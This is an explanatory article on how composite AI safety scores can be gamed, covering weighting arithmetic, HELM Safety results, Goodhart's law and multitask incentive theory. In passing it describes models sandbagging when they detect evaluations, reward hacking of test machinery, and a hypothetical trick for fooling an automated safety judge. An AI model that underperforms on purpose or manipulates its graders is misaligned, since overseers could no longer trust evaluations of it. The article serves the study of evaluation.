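# Proxy substitution in composite safety scores for AI systems

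## What a composite safety score is and what it stands in for

A composite safety score is a single number or grade that summarises an AI system's results on several safety tests. University groups, non-profits, industry bodies and developers publish these scores, mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Buyers and journalists use them to compare models, and regulators have begun to rely on the underlying tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists the places where the EU AI Act relies on such tests, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. The optimiser is whatever raises the score, such as a training algorithm, a selection procedure or a developer. Proxy substitution occurs when the optimiser improves what is easy to measure instead of the safety that the measurement should indicate.

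A composite safety score can rise without any change in the model itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports the reasoning model R1's average score on six public safety benchmarks, with and without an external filter. The filter checks each user message against a keyword list and passes flagged conversations to a second model, which decides whether to retract the reply. With the filter on, the average rose from 85.9 to 95.0. The whole rise came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where the score went from 35.0 to 89.3. For each of the other five benchmarks, the paper gives a single figure for both conditions.

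DeepSeek also ran a test with 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. A judge model sorted each answer into unsafe, rejection or safe, where "safe" meant a relevant answer that acknowledged the risk and cautioned the user. The filter cut unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%, but rejections rose from 5.6% to 27.3%, so the share of safe answers fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. DeepSeek says it prefers safe answers to rejections because they can warn the user. By that standard the filtered system did slightly worse, even though its average score was nine points higher. The filter also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so anyone who downloads R1 and runs it without the filter gets a model that gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time under jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training.

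DeepSeek added the filter to protect its service, and nothing suggests that it was trying to raise the average. The case shows the gap that makes proxy substitution possible, but substitution itself requires a person or an algorithm to pursue the score.

### Benchmark, construct and proxy

Eriksson and colleagues use "benchmark" to mean a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents some task or ability, and that a community of researchers typically picks as a shared basis for comparing models. The construct is the quality that a score should measure, such as resistance to misuse. Test designers cannot measure a construct directly, so they use a proxy, a quantity that a machine can count. The most common proxy in safety testing is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A composite safety score combines several benchmarks and therefore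 several proxies.

How far a proxy can sit from the harm it stands for is easy to underestimate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass/fail rate. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people actually send such requests. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. The two rates look similar. But self-harm requests make up about 0.05% of real conversations in their data and sexual ones about 5.9%, so the formula gives roughly 1 unrefused request in 90,000 messages for the first and 1 in 110 for the second. (The paper's own table prints a lower figure for sexual content, which its inputs do not yield.)

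A proxy can also mislead when no one is optimising for it. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) concludes that a DeepSeek model for images and text looked safe because of its limitations rather than robust safety training. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) counted replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied. For the smallest of twelve models, these made up 31.1% of replies to jailbreak prompts. Pal treats them as a sign of unreliability and gives them no safety credit, but a cruder scoring rule would count them as safe.

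### How a composite comes about

The builder of a composite safety score first has to decide what "safety" covers. HarmBench counts writing out copyrighted song lyrics as a failure, and DeepSeek traced R1's low score there to requests of this kind. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* includes overconfidence on hard academic questions. Neither choice is absurd, and no outside authority settles what should count. Eriksson and colleagues, after reviewing about 110 critical studies, endorse the view that no benchmark is neutral, because technical and moral decisions are intertwined in all of them.

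The builder then picks benchmarks, and so adopts the prompts, languages and harms that each benchmark's authors chose. There are many to choose from. The announcement of *HELM Safety* (2024), a composite from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

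Evaluators have considerable discretion in judging responses, and three different measurements share the name HarmBench. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a data page on the benchmark, the original version wraps each request in 16 attack methods and uses a classifier built on Llama-2-13B to judge the replies. HELM Safety sends the same requests without the attacks and uses its own classifier. DeepSeek found the Llama judge unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o.

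Whoever writes the scoring rule decides how much credit a refusal gets. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives 1 point for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. In a 50-language test, DeepSeek gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and 0 for an unsafe answer. If the same rule is applied to the results of DeepSeek's 1,120-question test, turning on the filter raises R1's score from 73.7 to 86.0 out of 100, even though R1 gives fewer safe answers. The filter would lower the score only if a rejection earned less than about 23% of the credit for a safe answer.

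Next, the results need a common scale, because some tests run from 0 to 1 and others count failures, where lower is better. Pal, who builds a composite from four sub-scores, uses min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest result in the group from each model's result and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest results. A model's rescaled result therefore depends on which other models are in the group. Adding a model that does worse than all the rest raises every other model's rescaled result except the best one's, which stays at 1.

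Weighting and combining usually happen in one formula:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is a rescaled result and each w is its stated weight, the multiplier the builder assigns to it. The weights add up to 1. A plain average sets every weight to 1/n, which is also a choice. A weight can also be zero. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a developer's paper on its own model, reports two averages for its in-house robustness test, and the second leaves out the spam and flooding category. Pal instead uses a geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four sub-scores), so one low sub-score reduces the total more than it would in a plain average. One quantity enters Pal's composite twice and so gets extra weight.

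The last step is to publish the composite as a number, a rank or a grade. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page gives an A from 80 points and a B from 65, so scores of 65 and 79 share a grade while 79 and 80 do not. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports results from the October 2025 release of HELM AIR, a second Stanford composite. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.93 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.90, but on content safety GPT-5 scored 0.83 and Claude 0.88. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), from a vendor of such tests, the six best models each averaged above 83%, yet none of them responded safely most of the time on privacy and impersonation. *Yuvion LLM* soundly advises reading its composites together with the breakdown, though a single number is easier to quote than a table.

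### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version, cited in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The original is more useful for safety scores because it is about the collapse of a statistical relationship. Among models that nobody tuned to a test, refusal rate and resistance to misuse may correlate quite reliably. Once a developer tunes for refusal rate, we can no longer assume that they do.

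Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, describes a second kind of damage. The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Yu and colleagues cite both laws in criticizing safety benchmarks with fixed metrics.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four effects within Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* both summarise. In the regressional effect, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting the top scorer also selects for the difference between them, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. In the extremal effect, hard optimisation pushes a system into a range where the correlation seen in ordinary cases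 no longer holds. In the causal effect, raising the proxy does not raise the goal because something else had produced both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length and answer quality. In the adversarial effect, an agent with its own aims manipulates the proxy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how much harm comes from optimizing a measure in place of a goal, using the simple model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If ξ follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than huge values of the goal, then M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M, where scores are high mainly because of ξ. Benchmark scores have a ceiling, so the result applies to them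 only by analogy, but it does show that a proxy that works well across the full range of scores can still fail among the highest ones.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, requires evidence of the mechanism, not just a suspicious pattern, to place a real case under one of the four headings. We can tell that the DeepSeek filter comes close to the causal effect because the paper documents that the company filtered the replies without changing the model. Few published scores come with that much detail.

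### Three problems that resemble proxy substitution

Random measurement error is the most ordinary of them. Pal used 400 prompts per test phase, so a result near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about five points either way. Two equally safe models can score 48 and 52 and swap places on a second run. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate grades, lists the usual sources of this error in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*: the sampling of prompts, mistakes by the judge model, and varying replies to the same prompt. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the sampling error, but adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't fix a bad proxy. Random error and proxy problems are not fully separate, because judges do not always err at random. In Pal's data, agreement between the judge and a human checker fell steeply as models became easier to attack.

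Contamination occurs when test questions leak into the training data. Suppose a model has been trained on a benchmark's 400 harmful requests, along with examples of refusals. It will refuse those 400 but may well answer the same requests when they are reworded. Testing the model on new questions reveals the problem, because its score drops.

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on systems that exploited the test machinery or visible test cases instead of doing the intended task. In a safety test, a model might append a phrase that makes the automated judge label any reply harmless, which would work until the judge was repaired.

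Testing with more prompts, new prompts or a flawless judge does not prevent proxy substitution. If a developer trains a model to decline any message that mentions a weapon, its refusal rate goes up and stays up under all three remedies. Yet the model still gives as much help as before to a person who splits a dangerous request into innocent-looking steps.

Some cases are hard to classify. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) warn in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that models may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when they detect an evaluation. Suppose a model recognises a test of dangerous knowledge and gives wrong answers, which earns it a better safety score. If it recognises the questions from its training data, contamination played a part. It is also exploiting the test, which looks like reward hacking. If training on the score taught it to do this, looking harmless under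 test has replaced being harmless, which is adversarial proxy substitution. The right classification depends on how the model learned the behaviour, which outsiders can rarely find out.

### Composites in use

HELM Safety averages five benchmarks, and HELM AIR averages results over four broad categories of risk. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index is a plain average of six tests, including tests of resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to lie under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes Concordia AI's four Risk Indexes, one each for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, which are published with separate capability and safety scores. AILuminate grades are relative, so a good grade means that a chat system presents no more risk than a reference group of available models. EuroSafeAI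 converts results on four dimensions into a letter grade, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also has a Safety Index.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a different type of score because its experts grade companies on the American grade-point scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The previous edition (2025) included HELM Safety, HELM AIR and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks among its indicators, so it was partly built from other composite scores.

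## Stated weights and actual influence

A composite score gives each criterion a stated weight, which most readers take as a measure of its importance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, argue that this reading is usually wrong. They studied indexes of countries and universities, such as the UN's Human Development Index, but the arithmetic applies to any weighted sum. A criterion's actual influence is how much of the difference between models' composite scores it accounts for. This depends on its weight, how much models' scores on it vary, and how those scores correlate with scores on the other criteria. If every model scores 0.97 on a benchmark, the benchmark adds the same amount to every total and cannot affect the ranking, whatever its weight.

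Weights are correctly read as exchange rates. The ratio of two weights is the number of points on one criterion that make up for a lost point on the other. In a plain average, every rate is one to one. Index builders rarely present weights this way. In one common procedure, experts divide 100 tokens among the criteria, giving more to those they consider more important, as though more tokens would give a criterion more influence on the score.

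### The variance of a weighted sum

For the weighted sum S, with results s and weights w, the variance across models, the usual measure of how much they differ, is

V(S) = Σᵢ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ wᵢwⱼσᵢσⱼρᵢⱼ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of criterion i across the models, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between criteria i and j. Each weight is multiplied by a standard deviation, so halving a criterion's standard deviation has the same effect on differences in S as halving its weight. The second sum grows when criteria rise and fall together and turns negative when they move in opposite directions.

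To divide the variance among the criteria, psychometricians have used the "effective weight" since the late 1960s:

Iᵢ = wᵢ · Cov(sᵢ, S) / V(S)

Effective weights are shares of the composite's variance and add up to 1. Paruolo and colleagues prefer a different measure, partly because an effective weight can be negative, which makes no sense for a share of variance. They use the fraction of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if the criterion were held fixed. If the criterion and the composite are linearly related, this fraction equals their squared correlation. When criteria are correlated, these fractions can add up to more than 1, so effective weights are handier for splitting up a gap between two models.

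The paper's opening example is a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. Suppose the three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variance in the ratings, or 78%, and the other two for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for those two, but its formula gives 11%.) The dean can fix this by standardising the criteria, or rescaling them to the same variance. Now suppose the standardised scores for teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the overall rating is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, even though their weights are equal.

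Stated weights also differ from actual influence in real indexes. In the 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%, yet all four had roughly equal influence because they were so strongly correlated. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its pillars the same weight, but holding one fixed would have removed roughly two thirds of the variance in the index and holding the other fixed at most a tenth, because some pillars were negatively correlated.

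Choosing weights to produce the intended influence does not always fix this. Paruolo and colleagues tried it for five indexes, and four of them required at least one negative weight, meaning that doing better on a criterion would lower a country's or university's score. No builder could defend such a weight, so the intended influence was unattainable for those four indexes with the data they used.

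### HELM Safety

Stanford CRFM built HELM Safety from five benchmarks, each of which covers a different kind of risk:

- BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. It is the only one of the five that needs no judge model.
- SimpleSafetyTests has 100 short, plainly harmful requests. CRFM chose it as a lower bound, a test that any safe model ought to pass.
- HarmBench contributes 321 harmful requests, and CRFM described it as the hardest of the five.
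- Anthropic Red Team is a collection of 38,961 attempts to draw harmful replies out of a model.
- XSTest has 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It is the only benchmark in the set that penalises over-refusal.

Two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, score the replies on the last four benchmarks, and CRFM averages their scores. CRFM tried other judges, but they sometimes refused to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, graded only 73% of one weak model's HarmBench replies. Because the composite is a plain mean, every benchmark has a stated weight of 20%.

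The Future of Life Institute retrieved results for six models on 3 November 2025. The table below shows averages recalculated from its scores to three decimal places, including a column that excludes HarmBench.

| Model | HarmBench | Mean of the other four | HELM Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.9825 | 0.982 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.9825 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.9800 | 0.914 |
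| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.9675 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.9650 | 0.866 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.9475 | 0.838 |

Gemini trails GPT-5 by almost seven points on the full composite but by a quarter of a point on the other four benchmarks, a difference smaller than the rounding in the table.

The gap between the top and bottom models splits exactly into contributions from each benchmark. GPT-5 leads Grok-4 by 0.982 − 0.838 = 0.144. Their HarmBench scores differ by 0.58, and a fifth of that difference contributes 0.116, or 81% of the gap. The next table gives the contributions of the other benchmarks and each benchmark's effective weight across all six models.

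| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score | Contribution to the GPT-5 and Grok-4 gap | Stated weight | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 to 0.98 | 0.116 | 20% | 82% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.016 | 20% | 9% |
| BBQ | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.006 | 20% | 5% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.006 | 20% | 4% |
| XSTest | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.000 | 20% | under 1% |

The percentages come from only six models and would shift with a different group, but the pattern is far too lopsided to result from rounding. The squared correlation between HarmBench and the composite is 0.99, so for these models the HELM Safety score is very nearly the HarmBench score compressed into a narrower range.

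The cause is saturation, which means that nearly all models score near the maximum on a benchmark. CRFM saw signs of it at the launch in 2024 and called for harder tests. A saturated benchmark loses influence even though its weight stays the same, and the benchmarks on which models still differ gain influence. XSTest is the most affected. CRFM included it to catch models that refuse too much, but GPT-5 and Grok-4 have the same score on it, and it accounts for about half a percent of the differences among the six.

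The benchmarks' unequal influence is only partly a defect. A test that no longer separates models shouldn't decide a ranking, and HarmBench has its influence because models' scores on it still differ widely. Forcing equal influence would be worse, because CRFM would have to give more weight to differences that may be largely noise. To give the five benchmarks equal spread through the weights alone, it would have to cut HarmBench from 20% to about 2% and raise XSTest to about 34%. The models' XSTest scores are very close, and with 450 prompts, a score of 0.97 has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. The main problem is that the published description, five benchmarks on six categories of risk, suggests that the differences between scores reflect a wider range of risks than they do.

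A plain average does not always have this problem. In the Future of Life Institute's table for HELM AIR, the other Stanford composite, the four risk categories have actual influences of about 32%, 29%, 22% and 18% across eight models, against a stated 25% each. One category can still decide which of two models ranks higher when their scores are close. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes entirely from system and operational risks, where GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude 0.81. Claude has the higher average across the other three categories, at 0.93 to GPT-5's 0.91.

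### Where a developer can gain points

A developer can also use the same table to see which improvements would raise a model's average most. If Grok-4 reached a perfect score on the four benchmarks other than HarmBench, its average would rise by 0.042, to 0.880, and it would pass only DeepSeek R1. If it instead matched Claude on HarmBench and changed nothing else, its average would rise by 0.104, to 0.942, and it would move from last place to third.

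Among the top models, by contrast, GPT-5 can gain at most 0.004 from HarmBench and 0.006 each from BBQ and XSTest. Actual influence describes a group of models, while room for improvement is specific to each model, so a developer has to look at both. Neither measures how hard the points are to earn.

Most of the available points in HELM Safety come from refusing a few hundred undisguised requests, and a model can do that well while remaining fairly easy to jailbreak. The benchmark leaves out HarmBench's attacks. When CRFM ran nine models on both the plain requests and a version with adversarial text added, scores were on average 25.9% lower under attack. The ranking also changed, with GPT-4 Turbo falling from third to sixth and GPT-4o mini rising from fourth to second.

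### Duplicates

Two benchmarks that measure the same trait double its weight. If two criteria each have weight w and correlate perfectly, they act as one criterion with weight 2w and contribute twice as much variance to the composite score as two uncorrelated criteria with the same weights and spread.

Suppose CRFM added a sixth benchmark to HELM Safety on which the models scored exactly as they do on HarmBench. The gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4 would widen from 0.144 to 0.217, and 89% of it would come from HarmBench and its duplicate. If the sixth benchmark were instead saturated, with every model at 0.98, the gap would shrink to 0.120 and the models' ranking would stay the same. Either addition would make the list of benchmarks look more thorough.

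Pal's composite counts jailbreak success twice. One of its four sub-scores is the share of jailbreak prompts that succeed, and another is the "uplift", which is that share minus the success rate of the same requests without a jailbreak. Because the plain requests rarely succeed, the subtraction changes little, and the two sub-scores correlate at 0.996. Pal acknowledges the double count and offers the composite only as a description. The effect on individual models is modest. Mixtral-8x7B, which is weak against jailbreaks and fairly good otherwise, scores about 58 and would score about 62 without the duplicate.

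Few builders check for this, and overlap seems to be common. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined the results of 16 systems on a large collection of benchmarks for AI agents. The single combination of results that captures the most variation explained 67.1% of the variance between systems across whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Benchmarks with different names and tasks can therefore rank systems in much the same way once their tasks are averaged. These benchmarks measure capability, so the figures do not carry over to safety. For safety, an October 2026 psychometric audit of HELM Safety has examined whether its benchmarks share a common trait.

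### Scaling

Min-max scaling sets the worst model on each criterion to 0 and the best to 1, so a saturated benchmark covers the same range as HarmBench. Paruolo and colleagues point out that the variances within that range can still differ. A more serious problem is that scaled scores depend on which other models are in the group, so adding a model can reverse the order of two others.

HELM Safety averages its scores without min-max scaling, but its results can show what scaling would do. The scaled composites would be 0.78 for GPT-5, 0.73 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini. Suppose a seventh model scored 0.85 on SimpleSafetyTests and fell within the existing range on everything else. It would extend the bottom of the SimpleSafetyTests range, so Gemini's score of 0.97 would move from well below the top of the scale to near the top. Gemini's composite would rise to 0.75 and overtake Claude's,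 even though neither model had changed and the new model was worse than both at refusing obviously harmful requests.

Scaling also removes the score's absolute meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 100 in Pal's composite because it came first among twelve models on every sub-score, although 9.4% of jailbreak prompts still succeeded against it. A buyer who sees a safety score of 100 will probably not expect that many to succeed. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 0 because it came last on at least one sub-score and Pal combines the sub-scores with a geometric mean.

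Standardising also depends on the group, and Paruolo and colleagues add that it works poorly when results are very skewed and makes it hard to compare one year's edition with the next. Endpoints fixed in advance would avoid both problems, but the saturated benchmarks would lose their influence again.

Plain averages, min-max scaling, standardised scores and a count of head-to-head wins all rank the six models in the HELM Safety table in the same order, from GPT-5 down to Grok-4. The gaps between models depend on the method. Claude leads Gemini by more than five points in the published average but by almost nothing after standardising. Recomputing a composite under several defensible choices is a simple form of sensitivity analysis.

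### Ranking stability and social choice

One way to avoid the scaling problem is to discard the scores and keep only the rankings. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as a voting problem, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They call benchmarks that average scores cardinal and those that combine rankings ordinal. The most common ordinal rule is the mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across all tasks and opponents.

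Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no ranking-based voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks, where it says that no ordinal benchmark can satisfy four conditions at once. First, no single task may dictate the result. Second, if every task ranks model A above model B, the benchmark must too. Third, the order of A and B must depend only on how the tasks rank those two, not on which other models take part. Fourth, the rule must work for any combination of rankings. The mean win rate violates the third condition.

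The paper's example has three models and nine tasks. The models rank A, B, C on four tasks; B, C, A on three; and C, A, B on two. Counting head-to-head wins, A and B have 10 each and C has 7, so A and B tie for first. A fourth model, D, is then added. It loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six, beating A on the three tasks where A ranks last. B now has 19 wins and A has 16. (The paper prints 17 for A, but its rankings give 16.) B is now the sole winner, although the order of A, B and C has not changed on any task.

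Zhang and Hardt then measured how often this happens. They define diversity as how much the model rankings differ between tasks, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for random rankings. Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can move after a change that should not matter. For ordinal benchmarks, the change is adding weaker models. For cardinal benchmarks, it is adding random noise to a task's answer key, which shrinks the differences between models on that task without altering their order. In the variance formula, this reduces the task's σ, so the cardinal test in effect measures how much the ranking depends on influence that nobody chose.

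Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 across seven cardinal benchmarks and their reference cases, and 0.61 across eleven ordinal ones. Zhang and Hardt attribute the lower figure partly to missing results that they had to fill in. OpenLLM, whose tasks range from mathematics to common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and a model could move by as much as 86% of its ranking table. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13 and a largest move of 33%. These moves are worst cases, found by an algorithm that searched for the most damaging pattern of noise and could destroy up to 99% of a task's answers. With at least half of the answers intact, a model on OpenLLM could still move by 45% of the table.

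None of the cardinal benchmarks measured safety, but builders of safety composites face the same choice. They can combine near-duplicate tests, which gives a stable ranking but measures one thing several times. A composite that covers bias, weapons, privacy and over-refusal will contain tests that disagree, so its ranking depends heavily on scaling, weights and the list of competitors. Adding a benchmark therefore makes a composite either more redundant or less stable.

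Later work qualifies the theoretical result. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out that Arrow's theorem assumes any combination of rankings can occur, whereas the rankings from real metrics follow regular patterns. They prove that simple majority voting gives a consistent ranking under certain conditions, such as single-peakedness. This condition holds when the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. In the HELM version of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, single-peakedness held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics.

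It failed somewhere in the remaining combinations, which are the majority. In 51 of the 57 subjects, the paper found three models and three metrics of accuracy and efficiency for which majority voting produces a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. When the ranking used average ranks, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. On world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all fifteen models already ranked, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

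*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates the minimum number of tasks a developer must train on to put a given model in first place, assuming that training on a task brings the model to the top of that task's ranking. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks under the plain average and 22 under the mean win rate. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the medians were 16 and 44.5. The mean win rate is thus harder to rig by training on the test, although its rankings are easier to change by adding models.

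HELM Safety uses a plain average of only five benchmarks. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had a perfect HarmBench score and its other scores stayed the same, it would average 0.984, just above GPT-5's 0.982. A change in one benchmark could therefore be enough to move it above GPT-5, although the margin is within the rounding of the published scores.

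## How an optimiser divides effort among the criteria

A developer that wants a higher composite score has limited staff, data and computing power, so it must choose which criteria to work on. That choice depends on each criterion's weight and on how hard the criterion is to improve. Long before AI benchmarks existed, economists studied the same problem in jobs where an employer wants several things done but can measure only some of them. In their models, workers put their effort into whatever raises the measured total most easily, which may not be what the employer most wants done.

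### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide among the criteria of a composite. Quality on criterion i is

qᵢ = kᵢ√eᵢ

where eᵢ is the effort on that criterion and kᵢ is how readily quality responds to it. The square root builds in diminishing returns, since doubling the quality takes four times the effort. The developer wants the largest possible weighted sum S = Σ wᵢkᵢ√eᵢ. At the best division, moving a little effort from one criterion to another cannot raise S, so the gain from one more unit, wᵢkᵢ/(2√eᵢ), must be the same everywhere. Solving for effort gives

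eᵢ ∝ (wᵢkᵢ)²

If an easy criterion has k = 3, a hard one has k = 1, and their weights are equal, the developer gets the highest composite score by putting 90% of the effort into the easy criterion and 10% into the hard one. The composite is then 15.8, and quality on the hard criterion is 3.2. With an even split, the composite would be 14.1 and quality on the hard criterion would be 7.1. The developer therefore gives up more than half of the quality on the hard criterion for a composite that is 12% higher.

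A criterion is "easy" here if further effort brings points quickly. A saturated benchmark is easy in the everyday sense, but a leading model has almost nothing left to gain on it, so the benchmark's k is close to zero.

Now the builder adds a second easy criterion, also with k = 3, and weights all three equally. The ratio becomes 9 to 9 to 1. The hard criterion's share of effort falls to 1/19, about 5%, and the hard quality drops by 27%. Nobody decided that the hard quality mattered less, but the optimiser moves effort to the new criterion because it gets a better return there.

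The table shows how the weights change the result.

| Criteria | Weights | Effort on the hard criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One easy, one hard | 50%, 50% | 10% |
| Two easy, one hard | 33.3% each | 5.3% |
| Two easy duplicates, one hard | 33.3% each | 2.7% |
| Two easy, one hard | 29.3%, 29.3%, 41.4% | 10% |
| Two easy, one hard | 25%, 25%, 50% | 18.2% |
| Two easy, one hard | 20%, 20%, 60% | 33.3% |

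To bring the hard criterion back to 10%, the builder has to give it √2 times the weight of each easy one. Keeping its weight at the original 50% raises it above 10%, because halving the weight of an easy criterion cuts the effort it attracts by more than half. A builder who adds an easy criterion should therefore take its weight from the other easy ones rather than from all criteria equally. Duplicate criteria make the problem worse, since the same work raises both scores. Setting weights this way requires knowing each k, which differs between developers and changes as models improve.

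A quality with no criterion has a weight of zero, so its share of effort is zero, however easy it would be to improve. Effort raises S only when it is spent on a criterion. The hard criterion still gets some effort because returns diminish. If quality rose in proportion to effort, the developer would put everything into the criterion with the largest wᵢkᵢ and leave the hard one with nothing.

### Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model

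*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the general theory. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent who chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Effort has a private cost to the agent, and each additional unit costs more than the last. The principal sees only noisy signals of the effort and pays a wage that rises linearly with them. The agent increases effort on each task until the extra pay from one more unit equals its extra cost.

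The paper's main example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills, but suppose that they cannot measure higher-order thinking at all. If the teacher is indifferent to risk and works on both, the best reward for basic skills is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of more effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of teaching higher-order thinking rises with the effort on it. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much higher-order teaching is lost when the teacher adds a unit of basic-skills teaching. The best reward for basic-skills teaching is therefore its direct benefit minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces. If a unit of basic-skills teaching displaces half a unit of equally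 valuable higher-order teaching, the reward should be half the direct benefit. If the teaching displaced is worth more than the direct benefit, the reward should be negative. If the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger than the direct benefit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus for the measurable task does harm. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the care that goes into it. The model assumes that the contractor finds an hour on either task equally burdensome, that the contractor is content to work up to some number of hours without a bonus, and that work done without any care is worthless to the homeowner. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour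 spent on finishing on time pays more than an hour spent on care. The contractor then puts no hours into care, so the best contract has no bonus.

A developer may resemble this contractor. It has its own reasons to make a model safe, such as its reputation and legal liability, and a published score could draw its effort away from safety qualities it would otherwise have worked on. A training algorithm has no such reasons, so a quality left out of its objective improves only as a by-product.

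The theory fits some patterns in business. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of stores owned by the same chains typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchisee owns the store and so bears the loss if its long-term value declines, whereas a salaried manager with a sales bonus could neglect that value. This is evidence about people who work for money, and other explanations are possible. The paper also mentions an early case of test contamination, in which a geography teacher in South Carolina gave her class answers to the statewide tests in 1989 to improve her own rating.

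A principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. In a composite whose weights add up to 1, the builder always does both at once, because raising one criterion's weight lowers the combined weight of the others.

### Distorted measures

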